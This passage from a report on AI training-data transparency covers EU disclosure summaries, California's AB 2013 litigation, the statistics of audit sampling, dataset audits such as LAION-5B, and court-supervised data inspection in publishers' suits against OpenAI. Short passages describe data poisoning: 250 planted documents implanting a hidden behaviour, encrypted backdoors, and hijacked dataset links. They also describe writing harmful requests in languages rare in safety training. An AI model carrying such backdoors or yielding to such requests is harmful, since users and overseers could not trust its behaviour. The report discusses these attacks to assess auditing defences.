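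The Office can also evaluate models and restrict their access to the European market (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). These powers are much stronger than those of a university ranking, and they make the AI Office a forum in Bovens's sense, able to ask questions and impose sanctions. For training data, though, the Commission may verify that a developer filled in the form correctly, but it has said that it will not check individual works or whether particular content was in the training data. An author who thinks a summary is false therefore has to gather evidence herself.

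She can at least bring that evidence to the AI Office, which has opened a complaints tool and a channel for whistleblowers. According to Mondaq's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*, the Commission can also act on "qualified alerts" from a panel of independent scientists. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, reports that signatories of the code of practice promise to publish information that lets affected rightsholders learn which crawlers the signatories use. A company that leaves crawler names out of its summary may therefore have given them elsewhere.

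### xAI's challenge to AB 2013

xAI's lawsuit, known as *xAI v. Bonta* after California's attorney general, is the main legal challenge to these rules. The company bases its trade-secret argument on the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution and its argument about forced speech on the First. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block enforcement against xAI while the case continued. xAI asked the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, to reverse that refusal on 18 November. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. Because the appeal concerns a temporary block, a ruling on it would not necessarily settle whether AB 2013 is constitutional.

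The trade-secret argument depends on how much a summary reveals. Open Future's *Advancing Training Data Transparency in the EU AI Act* (2024) answers a similar complaint from a technology industry group. Under EU law, information is a trade secret only if it is secret, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its owner takes reasonable steps to protect it. A public website or a downloadable dataset does not meet the first condition, and a summary of private data does not let a competitor reconstruct the data. American law is different, so this reasoning does not decide the California case.

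A narrower objection is still possible: the choice of sources can be secret even when each source is public, and a competitor might learn something from a complete list. Open Future expects the big developers' domain lists to look nearly identical because they all collect as much of the public web as they can. This is plausible, but as of August 2026 no developer had published a list that could confirm it. In any case, AB 2013 does not require a list of domains. xAI has also published EU summaries for Grok 4.5 and its voice model, so it is hard for xAI to claim that anything in them is secret. The claim is stronger for details that only California requires, such as when a developer first used each dataset.

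### What food labels suggest about enforcement

Supporters of data summaries often compare them to nutrition labels. Shen and colleagues think the comparison is apt but discouraging, because American regulators have rarely checked whether food labels are true. In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tested random samples and found that 48 percent of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture still gave up on random testing, and between 1998 and 2008 the FDA obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels. Consumers cannot sue under federal law, but competitors can. The juice company POM Wonderful won the right to sue Coca-Cola over misleading claims about pomegranate juice.

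Shen and colleagues call this an enforcement gap, and it is large in California. AB 2013 does not assign enforcement to any agency. The attorney general can sue under the state's Unfair Competition Law, but the penalty is at most $2,500 per violation, which is unlikely to outweigh a developer's fear of copyright suits. In Europe, a company with €10 billion in turnover could face a fine of €300 million. Private parties in California must show that they lost money because of the failure to disclose, which is harder for an author to prove than that a company copied her book. Even then, they cannot collect the civil penalties.

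Training data is also harder to check than food. A laboratory can buy a carton of juice and measure its vitamin C, but a customer who pays for access to a model can't measure what was in its corpus. Shen and colleagues think even the broad figures that AB 2013 requires are too general to verify from the model alone.

They also describe an impact gap, in which accurate disclosures fail to change what companies do. Readers may not understand the information, as with the 50 disclosure forms that can accompany an American home loan. Readers may also have no alternative if every good model was trained on much the same web pages. Whether they have one varies by product. A company that wants an image generator trained on licensed pictures can choose Bria, but it would struggle to find a leading chatbot trained only on licensed text.

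Disclosure rules can also lead companies to give useless information. After the United States required food labels to declare sesame, more foods listed it as an ingredient, because companies were less likely to face penalties for declaring too much than too little. Google's statement that its datasets may include copyrighted material has a similar weakness. It protects Google from the charge of hiding something, but it applies to nearly all the text on the web, and an author cannot learn from it whether the datasets include her book.

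### Contents, reasons and liability

Orr doubts that even a full account of the contents would be enough. Companies build datasets through many improvised decisions, which their documentation later presents as a tidy sequence. Readers learn what is in the data but not why, so they cannot contest the choice. For example, nobody outside the leading companies knows how their crawlers prioritise pages, although research on crawlers suggests that prioritisation can favour older, well-linked, English-language sites. Someone who learns that a corpus contains little Maltese would need to know whether the crawler missed Maltese pages or a quality filter removed them, because the remedies differ.

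This objection is a good one when the complaint is about whom the data represents. It matters less to a novelist who complains that the company copied her book, whatever its reasons. Reasons are also harder to verify than contents, because a developer can write a respectable explanation for almost any filter afterwards. The most credible reasons come with evidence, such as the experiments the Olmo team published to explain its data mixture.

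Supporters of the summaries can reply that most people do not need to read them. Shen and colleagues recommend designing disclosures for intermediaries, such as journalists, academics and nonprofits, and giving companies a standard format. Europe's experience supports this advice. Every developer there must answer the same questions, so the AI Accountability Lab could grade 64 summaries on one scale and notice that the domain lists were missing. This would be harder with California's free-form statements.

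In practice, the format is only partly standard. Maynard found summaries in PDFs, a plain text file and an interactive page whose source code he had to read to extract the answers. There is no official register, so finding the documents takes a lot of work. Shen and colleagues propose a single website where every company would submit its form, and this would solve the problem with little effort.

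A written answer also creates a risk for a company that lies. The Commission expects summaries to be accurate and comprehensive, and it can fine developers that break the rules. In California, competitors harmed by a false statement may have a claim under the Unfair Competition Law. Somebody still has to discover the lie, and an employee who knows the data is better placed to do that than a reader of the summary. The risk of being caught may keep some companies honest, but it also encourages vague wording, because a company that says it "may" use a source can hardly be wrong. Precise questions make vague answers harder to give. The AI Office could begin with the missing domain lists, since it can see that a field is blank without examining any training data.

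## Released subsets of a training corpus

A released subset contains actual training documents, while the summaries that the law requires only describe the data. Outsiders can read and search these documents and compare them with the developer's description. How the documents were selected determines what outsiders can infer about the rest of the corpus. The European list of top domains leaves out small websites by design, for example, and Arena chose which conversations to release. Outsiders need a random selection to draw conclusions about the documents they cannot see.

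### Random samples, chosen parts and stand-ins

In a simple random sample, every document has the same known chance of selection. Hugging Face offers samples like this, of about 10, 100 and 350 billion tokens, from FineWeb, its collection of about 15 trillion tokens of web text. A researcher who can't store it all can study the smallest sample and expect its mix of topics to match the whole closely. The full dataset is also public, so anyone who doubts a sample can check it against the whole, which outsiders can't do when a company releases a sample from a secret corpus.

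More often, the developer publishes the part it wants or has the right to share. Nvidia does this with the data for its Nemotron models. Subset access, as Shen and colleagues define it, also includes releasing a few examples that only illustrate the data's format. They note that such samples give some insight into the real data but do not reveal all of the developer's choices.

Outsiders also study public datasets as stand-ins for secret ones. The best-known example is *Inside the secret list of websites that make AI like ChatGPT sound smart*, a Washington Post analysis of C4 by Kevin Schaul, Szu Yu Chen and Nitasha Tiku, published in April 2023. Google built C4 by filtering a single Common Crawl snapshot from 2019. Working with the Allen Institute for AI, the journalists ranked about 10 million of its websites by the number of tokens each supplied. Google's patent search site came first,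 followed by Wikipedia and the document-sharing site Scribd. Two sites that publish state voter records were in the top 100, and b-ok.org, a notorious source of pirated e-books, ranked 190th. Readers could also look up their own websites.

As Hugging Face pointed out that year, the Post analysed C4 because it could not see the data behind ChatGPT. The ranking is good evidence of what a large web crawl contains and what one set of filters lets through, but weak evidence of what OpenAI trained on, since OpenAI may have used other snapshots and filters. Finding b-ok.org in C4 gives an author a reason to ask OpenAI about that site, but does not show that OpenAI trained on it. The evidence is much stronger against Meta, which reported that C4 made up 15 percent of the training mix for its first Llama model.

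### Nvidia's partial release

In 2025, Nvidia released 6.6 trillion tokens of pretraining data with Nemotron Nano 2 and called the release the majority of the data. It had trained the largest version of the model on 20 trillion tokens. For the next family of models, *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) promised the release of "all data for which we hold redistribution rights", more than 10 trillion tokens.

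Neither figure is enough to calculate what share of the corpus is public. For a more recent model, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, Nvidia (2026) lists six collections of pretraining data that add up to about 12 trillion tokens, and says the model was trained on more than 20 trillion. If Nvidia used every token only once, it has released at most 60 percent. But developers usually repeat their best data, so the released share of distinct text could be much higher. It could also be lower if some of the released text was not used to train the model.

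The missing percentage matters more because the withheld data differs from the rest, as Nvidia withholds some data because other companies own it. Nvidia's *nemotron-3-nano-30b-a3b* (2025), the model card for Nemotron 3 Nano, names four private third-party datasets, including a translation database from TAUS and programming problems from HackerRank. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) lists Reddit data among the sources for the largest model in the family, but Nvidia's descriptions of the six collections don't mention Reddit. An auditor therefore can't use the public part to estimate how much commercially owned text or Reddit conversation the whole corpus contains.

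Anyone can download a small sample of the released data, but Nvidia requires approval for the remaining code, mathematics and multilingual data. The sample in the 2025 release consists of ten subsets that Nvidia calls representative, without explaining how it drew them. For 747.4 billion tokens of code, that release contained only metadata for rebuilding the dataset from GitHub. In *Can Open Be Too Open?*, Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026) consider a list of pointers to files weaker than a copy, because the files can change or disappear. Their example is RedPajama, an open dataset whose books portion is no longer available.

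Nvidia's documentation lets readers ask much more precise questions than a typical legal summary does. Nvidia used one synthetic dataset to train Nemotron 3.5 Lightning to choose between software patches. It lists SWE-bench Verified, the coding benchmark that OpenAI abandoned partly because of contamination, among that dataset's sources. It also reports on the same page that the model scores 51.6 percent on the benchmark. Readers therefore have good reason to ask whether the training data includes the test tasks themselves, which Nvidia does not explain.

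A developer that cannot release all of its training data can still report how much is missing. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) describes Soofi S, a model built by a consortium with German government funding. The team cannot release its commercially licensed sources, but it publishes each source's token count, number of repetitions and share of the training mix. It also lists the sources it considered and left out. If the figures are right, readers can calculate how much of the mix is unavailable to them.

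Releasing all the data collected for a model can still misdescribe what it was trained on. The Soofi S team assembled about 23.1 trillion tokens for the first phase of training and used 20 trillion, so roughly 13 percent of the pool went unused in that phase. In the terms introduced earlier, publishing the entire pool would give perfect recall for the phase but imperfect precision.

### What a random sample can show

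Suppose a developer releases a random fraction *f* of its corpus, and the corpus contains *K* documents of a certain kind. Each of them has a chance of 1 − *f* of staying out of the sample. The chance that all *K* stay out is (1 − *f*)^*K*, so

P(the sample contains at least one) = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*K*.

This is exact if the developer selects each document independently. A fixed-size sample gives almost the same result when the corpus is large.

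If the corpus contains one copy of an author's book (*K* = 1), her chance of finding it in the released subset is *f*, the fraction released. If the developer releases 1 percent of the corpus, the book will be missing from 99 of every 100 possible samples, so not finding it is almost no evidence that the corpus lacks it.

A random sample of a corpus is more likely to include at least one document from a group than any one particular document. In 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that 250 planted documents were enough to implant a hidden behaviour in models of various sizes. A sample of 0.1 percent of the corpus has a 22 percent chance of including at least one of 250 documents, and a sample of 1 percent has a 92 percent chance. For a large group of *K* documents, a 95 percent chance requires a sample of about 3/*K* of the corpus,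 which is 1.2 percent for 250 documents.

Estimating how common something is in a corpus takes far less data than finding a few rare documents. If 7 percent of a corpus is about medicine, a random sample of 10,000 documents will usually put the share between 6.5 and 7.5 percent, whether the corpus holds a million documents or several billion. Olmo 3's pretraining mix has 3.87 billion documents, so a sample of 10,000 is less than 0.0003 percent of it. That sample would be enough for an auditor who wants to know which topics the mix covers, but it would have less than one chance in 1,500 of including any of 250 planted documents.

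Nvidia's *Nemotron-3-Super-120B-A12B-BF16*, the card for another model in the family, describes scans for personal information that used 3,000 samples from each dataset. Even if a scan of 3,000 random documents finds nothing, the true rate could be as high as about one in 1,000, at 95 percent confidence. In a dataset of a billion documents, that would allow for about a million documents with personal information. Nvidia chose 3,000 to maximise the accuracy of its embedding software, not to find rare documents. The scans did flag some business email addresses and phone numbers in web and news data, which Nvidia says it removed.

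The formula gives the chance that the sample contains at least one relevant document, but a reader also has to recognise it. If she recognises each relevant document with probability *r*, her chance of finding at least one falls to 1 − (1 − *fr*)^*K*. With a 1 percent sample and 250 planted documents, recognising one in ten lowers the chance from 92 percent to 22 percent. That recognition rate may be optimistic for a deliberate attack. Zingg and colleagues cite research in which attackers encrypted the hidden behaviour, and other work in which the harmful text never appeared word for word in the training data.

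An author's chance of finding her book in a released sample also depends on whether the developer samples whole documents or passages. Suppose the developer cuts every document into passages of 500 tokens and releases a random 1 percent of them. A novel of 130,000 tokens becomes 260 passages, so its author has a 93 percent chance of finding some of it in the sample, compared with 1 percent if whole documents were sampled. This is much better for authors, and it reveals very little of anyone's book, since the sample would include fewer than three passages from the novel on average. Someone whose medical record fills a single passage would still have only a 1 percent chance of finding it.

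These calculations do not apply if the developer picks the sample. A developer that knows where 250 embarrassing documents are can publish half the corpus without including any of them. Omissions can also be innocent. If lawyers remove every document with a doubtful licence before release, an author who searches the remainder for unlicensed books will find fewer than the model trained on, or none.

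### Fixing the corpus before drawing the sample

An outsider can draw the sample, but she needs some assurance that the developer will not change the corpus after seeing her choices. The commitments that Rajore and colleagues proposed for private benchmarks would also work for a training corpus. A commitment is like a locked box that the developer hands over before she chooses. The developer cannot change what is inside and opens the box later on request.

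A hash function is the usual way to build such a box. SHA-256, a common one, turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, but changing one comma gives a completely different one, and nobody knows how to make two files with the same string. Before hashing a document, the developer attaches a long random number to it. Otherwise, anyone who could guess the exact text could hash the guess and see whether it matched. (That would be useful to an author with the right edition of her own book, but also to a stranger checking for somebody's medical record.)

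Olmo 3's pretraining mix would need about 124 gigabytes of hashes, at 32 bytes for each document. A hash tree, which the cryptographer Ralph Merkle devised, reduces this to a single hash. The developer joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats the process until one hash, the root, remains. For a training corpus, the whole procedure could work like this:

1. The developer numbers its documents, builds the tree, and publishes the root and the number of documents.
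2. The auditor then chooses document numbers at random. If the public should not have to trust her either, she can take them from a public source of random numbers at a time that both sides agreed on beforehand.
3. The developer hands over each chosen document, its random number, and the neighbouring hash at each level of the tree. For 3.87 billion documents, this means 32 hashes, or about one kilobyte.
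4. The auditor recomputes the path from the document to the root. If the result differs from the published root, the developer has changed something.

A developer may refuse to release a chosen document on the grounds that it contains personal data or belongs to a licensor. If the developer can skip such documents freely, the sample is no longer random, so the audit needs a rule for refusals. The auditor can count every refusal as a possible violation, or read the document under supervision instead of receiving a copy.

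A developer could also pad the corpus with harmless text before committing to it. Padding reduces the auditor's chance of catching 250 planted documents if she draws a fixed number of documents, but not if she draws a fixed fraction of the corpus. In both cases it distorts her estimates of what the corpus contains.

The commitment also cannot show that the developer included everything, because a document left out in step 1 has no number for the auditor to draw. Nor does it show that the model was trained on this corpus; that requires a proof of training data. Commit-then-sample does provide an honest random sample of a fixed collection, and it takes negligible resources compared with training a model.

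### Illegal images in LAION-5B

Audits of fully public datasets show what outsiders can find when they can search everything, and how much of it a sample would have revealed. The most serious finding concerns LAION-5B, a dataset of 5.85 billion captioned images that the German nonprofit LAION released in 2022. Developers used parts of it to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. According to Hugging Face, LAION published the captions and the web addresses of the images, and users had to download the images themselves.

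In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that the dataset contained links to images of child sexual abuse. He could not look through the images himself because viewing or keeping such material is illegal. Instead, he used the dataset's own scores for unsafe content to choose candidates, and checked these against databases of hashes of known abuse images. Unlike the hashes in a commitment, these are designed to survive small changes to a picture. He then used image similarity to find more candidates, and a Canadian child protection centre helped confirm the results. The search found 3,226 suspected images, of which outside parties had confirmed about 1,008. Thiel considered this a significant underestimate, partly because many links no longer worked.

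LAION withdrew the dataset and, in August 2024, released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, after removing 2,236 links that matched lists from child protection organisations. The table applies the sampling formula to all three counts.

| Count | 0.01% sample | 0.1% sample | 1% sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,008 confirmed images | 10% | 64% | over 99.9% |
| 2,236 links removed by LAION | 20% | 89% | over 99.9% |
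| 3,226 suspected images | 28% | 96% | over 99.9% |

A random sample of 0.1 percent, or 5.85 million images, would probably have included at least one of the 3,226. An auditor with access to the hash databases could then have shown that LAION-5B had a problem. The expected number of such images in the sample was only one to three, however, so a few dead links could have hidden the problem completely. A check of 3,000 images, the sample size Nvidia used for its text datasets, would have had about a one in 600 chance of including any of them.

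To clean the dataset, LAION needed the address of every image it was going to remove. A 1 percent sample would have supplied about 32 of the 3,226 addresses. Full access made the removals possible, but it also let anyone download the original list before LAION withdrew it, and some of those copies presumably still exist.

### Personal documents in CommonPool

The 2025 audit of DataComp CommonPool, a public collection of 12.8 billion images and captions from the web, shows how much a small sample can reveal. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Rachel Hong and colleagues examined 0.1 percent of the collection. They found thousands of identity documents, including passports, driving licences and credit cards, and more than 800 CVs and cover letters that they could connect to real people through web searches. They also estimated that the software CommonPool's curators used to blur faces had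 missed about 102 million faces.

If that thousandth is typical, its 800 job applications mean the full collection contains about 800,000, with a sampling error of around 7 percent. The real number is probably higher, since the researchers counted only the ones they could confirm. This is enough to show that the curators' precautions failed on a large scale, and a regulator could act on it without the other 99.9 percent of the data.

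Someone checking whether her passport is in CommonPool has the same problem as the author with one book. A sample of 0.1 percent would miss a single copy 99.9 percent of the time. She would have to search the whole collection, as would anyone who wanted to remove every passport.

A random sample of a few hundred thousand pages from C4 would have been enough to show that patents and Wikipedia were among its largest sources, because each supplied many pages. But the Post could not have built its lookup tool from such a sample, because a small blog with ten pages in C4 would have had about a 1 percent chance of appearing in a sample of one page in a thousand.

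### Tracing Olmo's answers to their sources

The Allen Institute for AI went further in 2025 when it launched OLMoTrace. Within seconds, the tool highlights phrases in an Olmo model's answer that appear word for word in the training data and shows documents that contain them. At launch, it searched about 4.6 trillion tokens from all stages of training.

It can do this because the institute has prepared an index that lists every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows it. Looking up a phrase is like finding a word in a dictionary. The tool finds the longest stretches of the answer that match text in the corpus and discards common ones, such as "on the other hand", which appears in millions of documents. It then ranks the documents by their relevance to the conversation. In one of the developers' examples, a line in a Tolkien-style story by the model also appeared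 in fan fiction based on *The Hobbit*.

OLMoTrace depends on complete data more than any of the audits above. If a sentence occurs in only one training document, a tool with 1 percent of the corpus would report no match 99 percent of the time, and a user might conclude that the model had composed the sentence itself. Even with the whole corpus, OLMoTrace finds only exact matches, so it misses paraphrases and translations. Its developers caution that a match does not prove that the document caused the answer.

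### The case against publishing everything

These audits support the case for openness, because outsiders could not have made the same discoveries in a secret corpus. They also show how full release can expose the people in the data. Anyone who downloaded the small version of CommonPool received the same images of passports and CVs as the researchers. The images were already on the web, but a public dataset gathers them in one place, and deleting the original page does not delete the copies.

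Developers have tried to make public datasets easier to correct. Hugging Face says users of The Stack, a collection of source code, must keep their copies up to date so that programmers' removal requests take effect. Removal therefore depends on users' cooperation. A developer may also be unable to correct its own copy. On its card for Nemotron 3 Super, Nvidia answers a question about complying with people's requests to correct or remove their data: "No, not possible with externally-sourced data."

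Copyright is a separate obstacle to full release because publishing a corpus distributes copies of other people's work, which can infringe copyright even if a court allows the training. Publication also gives rightsholders evidence for lawsuits, and Zingg and colleagues argue that legal uncertainty has already reduced the amount of open training data. Owners of high-quality private data are also unlikely to let a developer publish it, so a developer committed to full release may have to train on worse data. Some developers respond by publishing only most of their data. Zingg and colleagues still classify Nemotron 3 and Hugging Face's SmolLM3 as fully transparent, although some of the training data for each is not public, so the label doesn't guarantee that a model's published data is complete.

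LAION reduced the copyright problem by publishing links, but that created a security problem. Zingg and colleagues cite research showing that an attacker can take control of web addresses on such a list and replace the content, so people who download the dataset later receive material its curators never saw. The developer could prevent this by publishing a hash of each file, but users would then have to discard every file that had changed for innocent reasons.

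Zingg and colleagues raise further security concerns about open data. One is that an attacker can count the languages in the data to find one that is rare in the safety training, then write harmful requests in it, because a model is more likely to comply with those. This risk seems modest, since an attacker can also find such a language by trying several on the model. Most of the added danger in their account comes from publishing a model's weights, which lets people remove its safety training cheaply, and a developer can publish data without the weights.

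Zingg and colleagues also worry that releasing all the training data could give people a false sense of security. Nobody can read billions of documents closely, and an attacker can disguise the planted ones. Public scrutiny is therefore less effective than it is for open-source software, where many readers can find and fix flaws, although defenders of openness often compare the two. Anyone who finds planted documents may still be unable to hold the developer responsible, because a stranger could have put them on a website that the developer later crawled. Users also cannot verify that the published data produced the published model.

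This is a good argument against treating open data as proof that a model is safe, but a much weaker one against using open data to find out what the data contains. The searches of LAION-5B and CommonPool did not depend on finding well-hidden documents or on linking the data to a particular model. Secrecy also does not fully protect the people whose data a company has collected, because researchers have extracted training text from closed models by querying them, as Zingg and colleagues acknowledge.

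The objections about personal data and copyright are strongest when anyone can download the whole corpus. They are weaker for a random sample of short passages from a committed corpus, especially if only a few auditors bound to confidentiality may read the sample. Such a sample would be enough to estimate how much personal or copyrighted material the corpus contains, and often to tell whether a particular novel is in it, but not to find one person's medical record.

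## Supervised inspection under court orders and access agreements

In copyright lawsuits, the plaintiffs' lawyers and experts have been able to search, under supervision, training data that developers will not publish. American law requires each side to hand over relevant evidence before trial, during a stage called discovery, and in these cases the evidence includes the training data. Other outsiders, mainly firms that evaluate AI models for safety, get access through contracts with the developer.

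The main example is the New York Times's suit against OpenAI and Microsoft, filed in December 2023. Other news publishers and several groups of authors have also sued OpenAI. Judge Sidney Stein presides over the cases in federal court in New York, and Magistrate Judge Ona Wang handles most disputes about evidence.

Plaintiffs need some evidence of copying before they can see the data. Matulionyte, in *AI, Copyright and Data Transparency*, notes that rightsholders first have to prove that a developer used their work, which secrecy makes especially hard. The Times and the authors used the models' answers as evidence. The Times attached examples of ChatGPT repeating its articles to its complaint. The authors pointed to detailed summaries and analyses of their novels, according to Advanced Television's *OpenAI has to open training data* (2024). A writer whose book did not show up in a model's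 answers in this way would find it much harder to get access to the data.

### Inside the inspection room

*Stipulation and Order re: Training Data Inspection Protocol* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2024) sets the rules for the Times's inspection. The two sides negotiated it, and Wang approved it. In California, Anthropic and a group of authors agreed to similar terms in *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order Regarding Training Data and Source Code Inspection* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025).

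| | OpenAI and the news publishers | Anthropic and the authors |
|---|---|---|
| Place | OpenAI's San Francisco office or another secure location | Anthropic's San Francisco office or another secure location |
| Who may enter | Lawyers and experts cleared under the court's confidentiality order, named five business days ahead | The same, named three days ahead |
| Machine | Secured laptop connected to the computer that holds the data | Secured computer without internet access |
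| Tools | Enough to view and search the data; OpenAI must approve additions | Python and four packages for data and text analysis; Anthropic adds others on reasonable request |
| Notes that may leave | File names, numbers of matches and match scores, but no training text | Names and categories of files, but no training text |
| Printouts | Limited portions for court papers; OpenAI has seven business days to supply them or object | Reasonable portions for court papers; Anthropic has five business days |
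| Costs mentioned | Plaintiffs pay for software they add | The same |

Everyone who enters must sign a non-disclosure agreement and a visitor log and show government photo identification. Phones and cameras stay outside. The developer's staff may watch from outside the room, but only to prevent copying. OpenAI must also provide a list of the datasets before the inspection and make reasonable efforts to let searches run overnight.

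The rule on notes still lets an expert leave with the number of Times articles found in each dataset, which is most of what she needs to measure the copying. To show a judge the articles themselves, she has to save the passages in a special folder and ask OpenAI to release them. If OpenAI objects and the two sides cannot agree, the court decides.

The protocols do not specify who pays for travel or experts' time, which are probably the largest costs. The Times's law firms had no offices in San Francisco, so their lawyers flew across the country to use OpenAI's laptops. The publishers have since asked the court to make OpenAI pay for the time their lawyers and experts spent there.

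A protocol can also cover only part of a corpus. Microsoft's protocol, set out in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order re: Training Data Inspection Protocol* (2025), is nearly identical to OpenAI's but defines training data as data used in post-training. Microsoft maintained that it had no part in the other stages of training, and the plaintiffs reserved the right to dispute this.

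Courts can go beyond supervised inspection and order a company to hand over data. In one of the authors' suits in California, a judge ordered OpenAI to produce a complete dataset called English Colang, according to Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025). The authors could therefore study all of it, but the court let OpenAI keep the dataset's size and technical specifications sealed from the public.

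### Erased results and disputed search tools

In September 2024, OpenAI told Wang that it did not have tools to search its training data efficiently. She approved a "sandbox", a tightly controlled environment in which the plaintiffs would search the data themselves. In a July 2026 motion for sanctions, the Times and the other publishers say there were nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week (News Plaintiffs, 2026). They also say OpenAI refused to install some of their software and shut down searches that were still running.

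In November 2024, OpenAI engineers erased the plaintiffs' programs and search results from one of the machines. The newspapers' teams had by then spent more than 150 hours searching, according to The Verge's *OpenAI erases evidence in training data lawsuit* (2024). OpenAI recovered some of the data, but not in a form that could reliably show how it had used the articles. Its lawyers called the erasure a "glitch", and the Times's lawyers wrote at the time that they had no reason to think it was intentional. The two sides then spent another three months negotiating searches that OpenAI would run itself.

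The July 2026 motion contains a much more serious allegation, that OpenAI had been able to search the data all along. It is about Project Giraffe, an internal effort to stop OpenAI's models from repeating training text. According to the News Plaintiffs, the project's staff had built tools to search the training datasets for the publishers' articles. They had also collected 78 million ChatGPT conversations by June 2023 and removed personal information from them.

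These are one side's claims, and much of the supporting testimony is redacted in the public version of the motion. In earlier exchanges quoted in the motion, OpenAI replied that the Giraffe tool did not do what the plaintiffs had asked for, and that its analysis addressed a different but closely related question. The distinction is plausible, since software that detects repeated text in a model's answers may not be able to list every Times article in a corpus. But if OpenAI's staff had searched the training data for those articles, what the company told the court in 2024 was at best misleading.

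In *Opinion & Order re: Monaco Deposition* (Wang, 2026), the court made the narrower finding that Vincent Monaco, the employee OpenAI chose to testify for it about Project Giraffe, was not adequately prepared, and that objections by OpenAI's lawyer had impeded the questioning. Judge Wang based this on the transcript and video of his testimony. Monaco had spent between two and five hours preparing for three topics and had spoken only to lawyers. He could name only four of the many people who had worked on the project, including himself. OpenAI's lawyer objected more than 200 times. Wang did not find that OpenAI had lied, but she ordered it to make Monaco available for another three and a half hours. The motion for sanctions relies heavily on what he said in that second session.

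### The sample of 20 million conversations

The publishers also wanted to know how often ChatGPT reproduces their articles. The evidence for that is in records of users' conversations, not in the training corpus. The dispute over those records is still the best public example of what can go wrong when a developer supplies a sample under a court order.

The publishers first asked for 120 million conversations from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI offered 20 million, which they accepted as a first step. OpenAI then declined to hand over the whole sample and, in a November 2025 letter to Wang, proposed instead to pick out the potentially relevant conversations, partly by searching for short runs of words that matched the publishers' articles (OpenAI, 2025). In a formal objection ten days later, it argued that more than 99.99 percent of the conversations had nothing to do with the case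 and that handing them over would invade users' privacy.

Even with that percentage, many conversations could be relevant. If 0.01 percent of the sample were relevant, that would be 2,000 conversations. OpenAI keeps tens of billions of conversations, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). At the same rate, 20 billion conversations would include 2 million relevant ones.

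Wang's order for the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York required OpenAI to produce the entire sample. She wrote that OpenAI had not explained why removing identifying details, together with the court's confidentiality order, would not protect its users. Stein upheld the decision in January 2026. According to *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs*, he agreed that even conversations that reproduce no articles may be relevant to OpenAI's defence of fair use, the American rule that permits some copying without a licence. The entire sample is also useful statistically, because nobody can calculate how common copying is from the matching conversations alone.

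A random sample of 20 million conversations is easily large enough for that calculation. It would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one example of something found once in 6.7 million conversations. But the sample may no longer have been random. According to the News Plaintiffs, OpenAI replaced more than a million of the selected conversations because it had deleted the originals, and another 731,402 because of a "processing error". Together, these replacements make up nearly 9 percent of the sample, which the motion rounds up to 10.

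Replacing 9 percent would do little harm if the missing conversations resembled the rest. The publishers' expert thinks they differed, and that the final sample contains too few conversations in which ChatGPT fetched web pages to answer a question. An outsider cannot tell from the published evidence whether the expert is right. But the replaced conversations outnumber the 2,000 relevant ones by more than 800 to one, so even a modest difference between deleted and surviving conversations could distort the result.

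Redactions also made the first version, which OpenAI delivered in December 2025, hardly usable. An AI tool had made 19 billion of them, more than 1,000 per conversation by Wang's estimate, and she called the data "unusable". OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions on 22 January 2026, a week before the deadline for collecting evidence. The publishers complain that this version still hides some of their names and web domains, which makes them harder to search for.

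The two sides also disagree about how much OpenAI deleted. In May 2025, Wang ordered the company to preserve conversations it would otherwise have deleted. *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025), which the parties agreed to later, ended the duty to preserve new conversations from 26 September. The publishers allege that OpenAI kept deleting conversations while the order was in force, including some in the sample.

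In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million conversations, from before it introduced its filter against repeating protected text (Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit*, 2026). She postponed a decision on sanctions. In July, the publishers asked for much stronger sanctions. They want her to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations and to treat it as established that ChatGPT reproduced their work on a substantial scale. In response, she told the parties to propose a schedule for further arguments (Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI faces discovery sanctions motion by New York Times*, 2026).

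### Why findings stay under seal

The public knows far more about the disputes over these inspections than about the results. The publishers' account of their search of the training data describes delays and lost files but doesn't say how many articles they found. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), most of Monaco's second deposition is also blacked out in the public court documents.

This follows from the protocols, which classify all the training data, and all notes about it, as highly confidential. In New York the label is "attorneys' eyes only". Such a label normally keeps material even from the lawyers' own clients, so a Times editor would not be allowed to read the list of Times articles in the corpus. The plaintiffs may challenge the label for particular documents, but the material stays confidential until OpenAI gives in or the court overrules it.

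Secrecy helps make the access possible. OpenAI would have resisted an inspection much harder if its competitors could read the results, and a court would have had more reason to refuse. The arrangement makes OpenAI accountable to the court in Bovens's sense, because the court can question the company, judge its answers and impose sanctions. It doesn't make OpenAI accountable to a novelist outside the lawsuit. Nor does it help a researcher who wants to know whether test questions were in the same data, since the lawyers are searching for their clients' work and may use printouts only for court papers.

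Some evidence becomes public later. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *Unsealed OpenAI emails bolster NYT copyright case* that in September 2026 the court unsealed messages in which OpenAI's head of ChatGPT described AI products as "largely substitutive" for publishers. The messages are relevant to the legal question of whether ChatGPT harms the market for news, but they do not reveal what is in the corpus.

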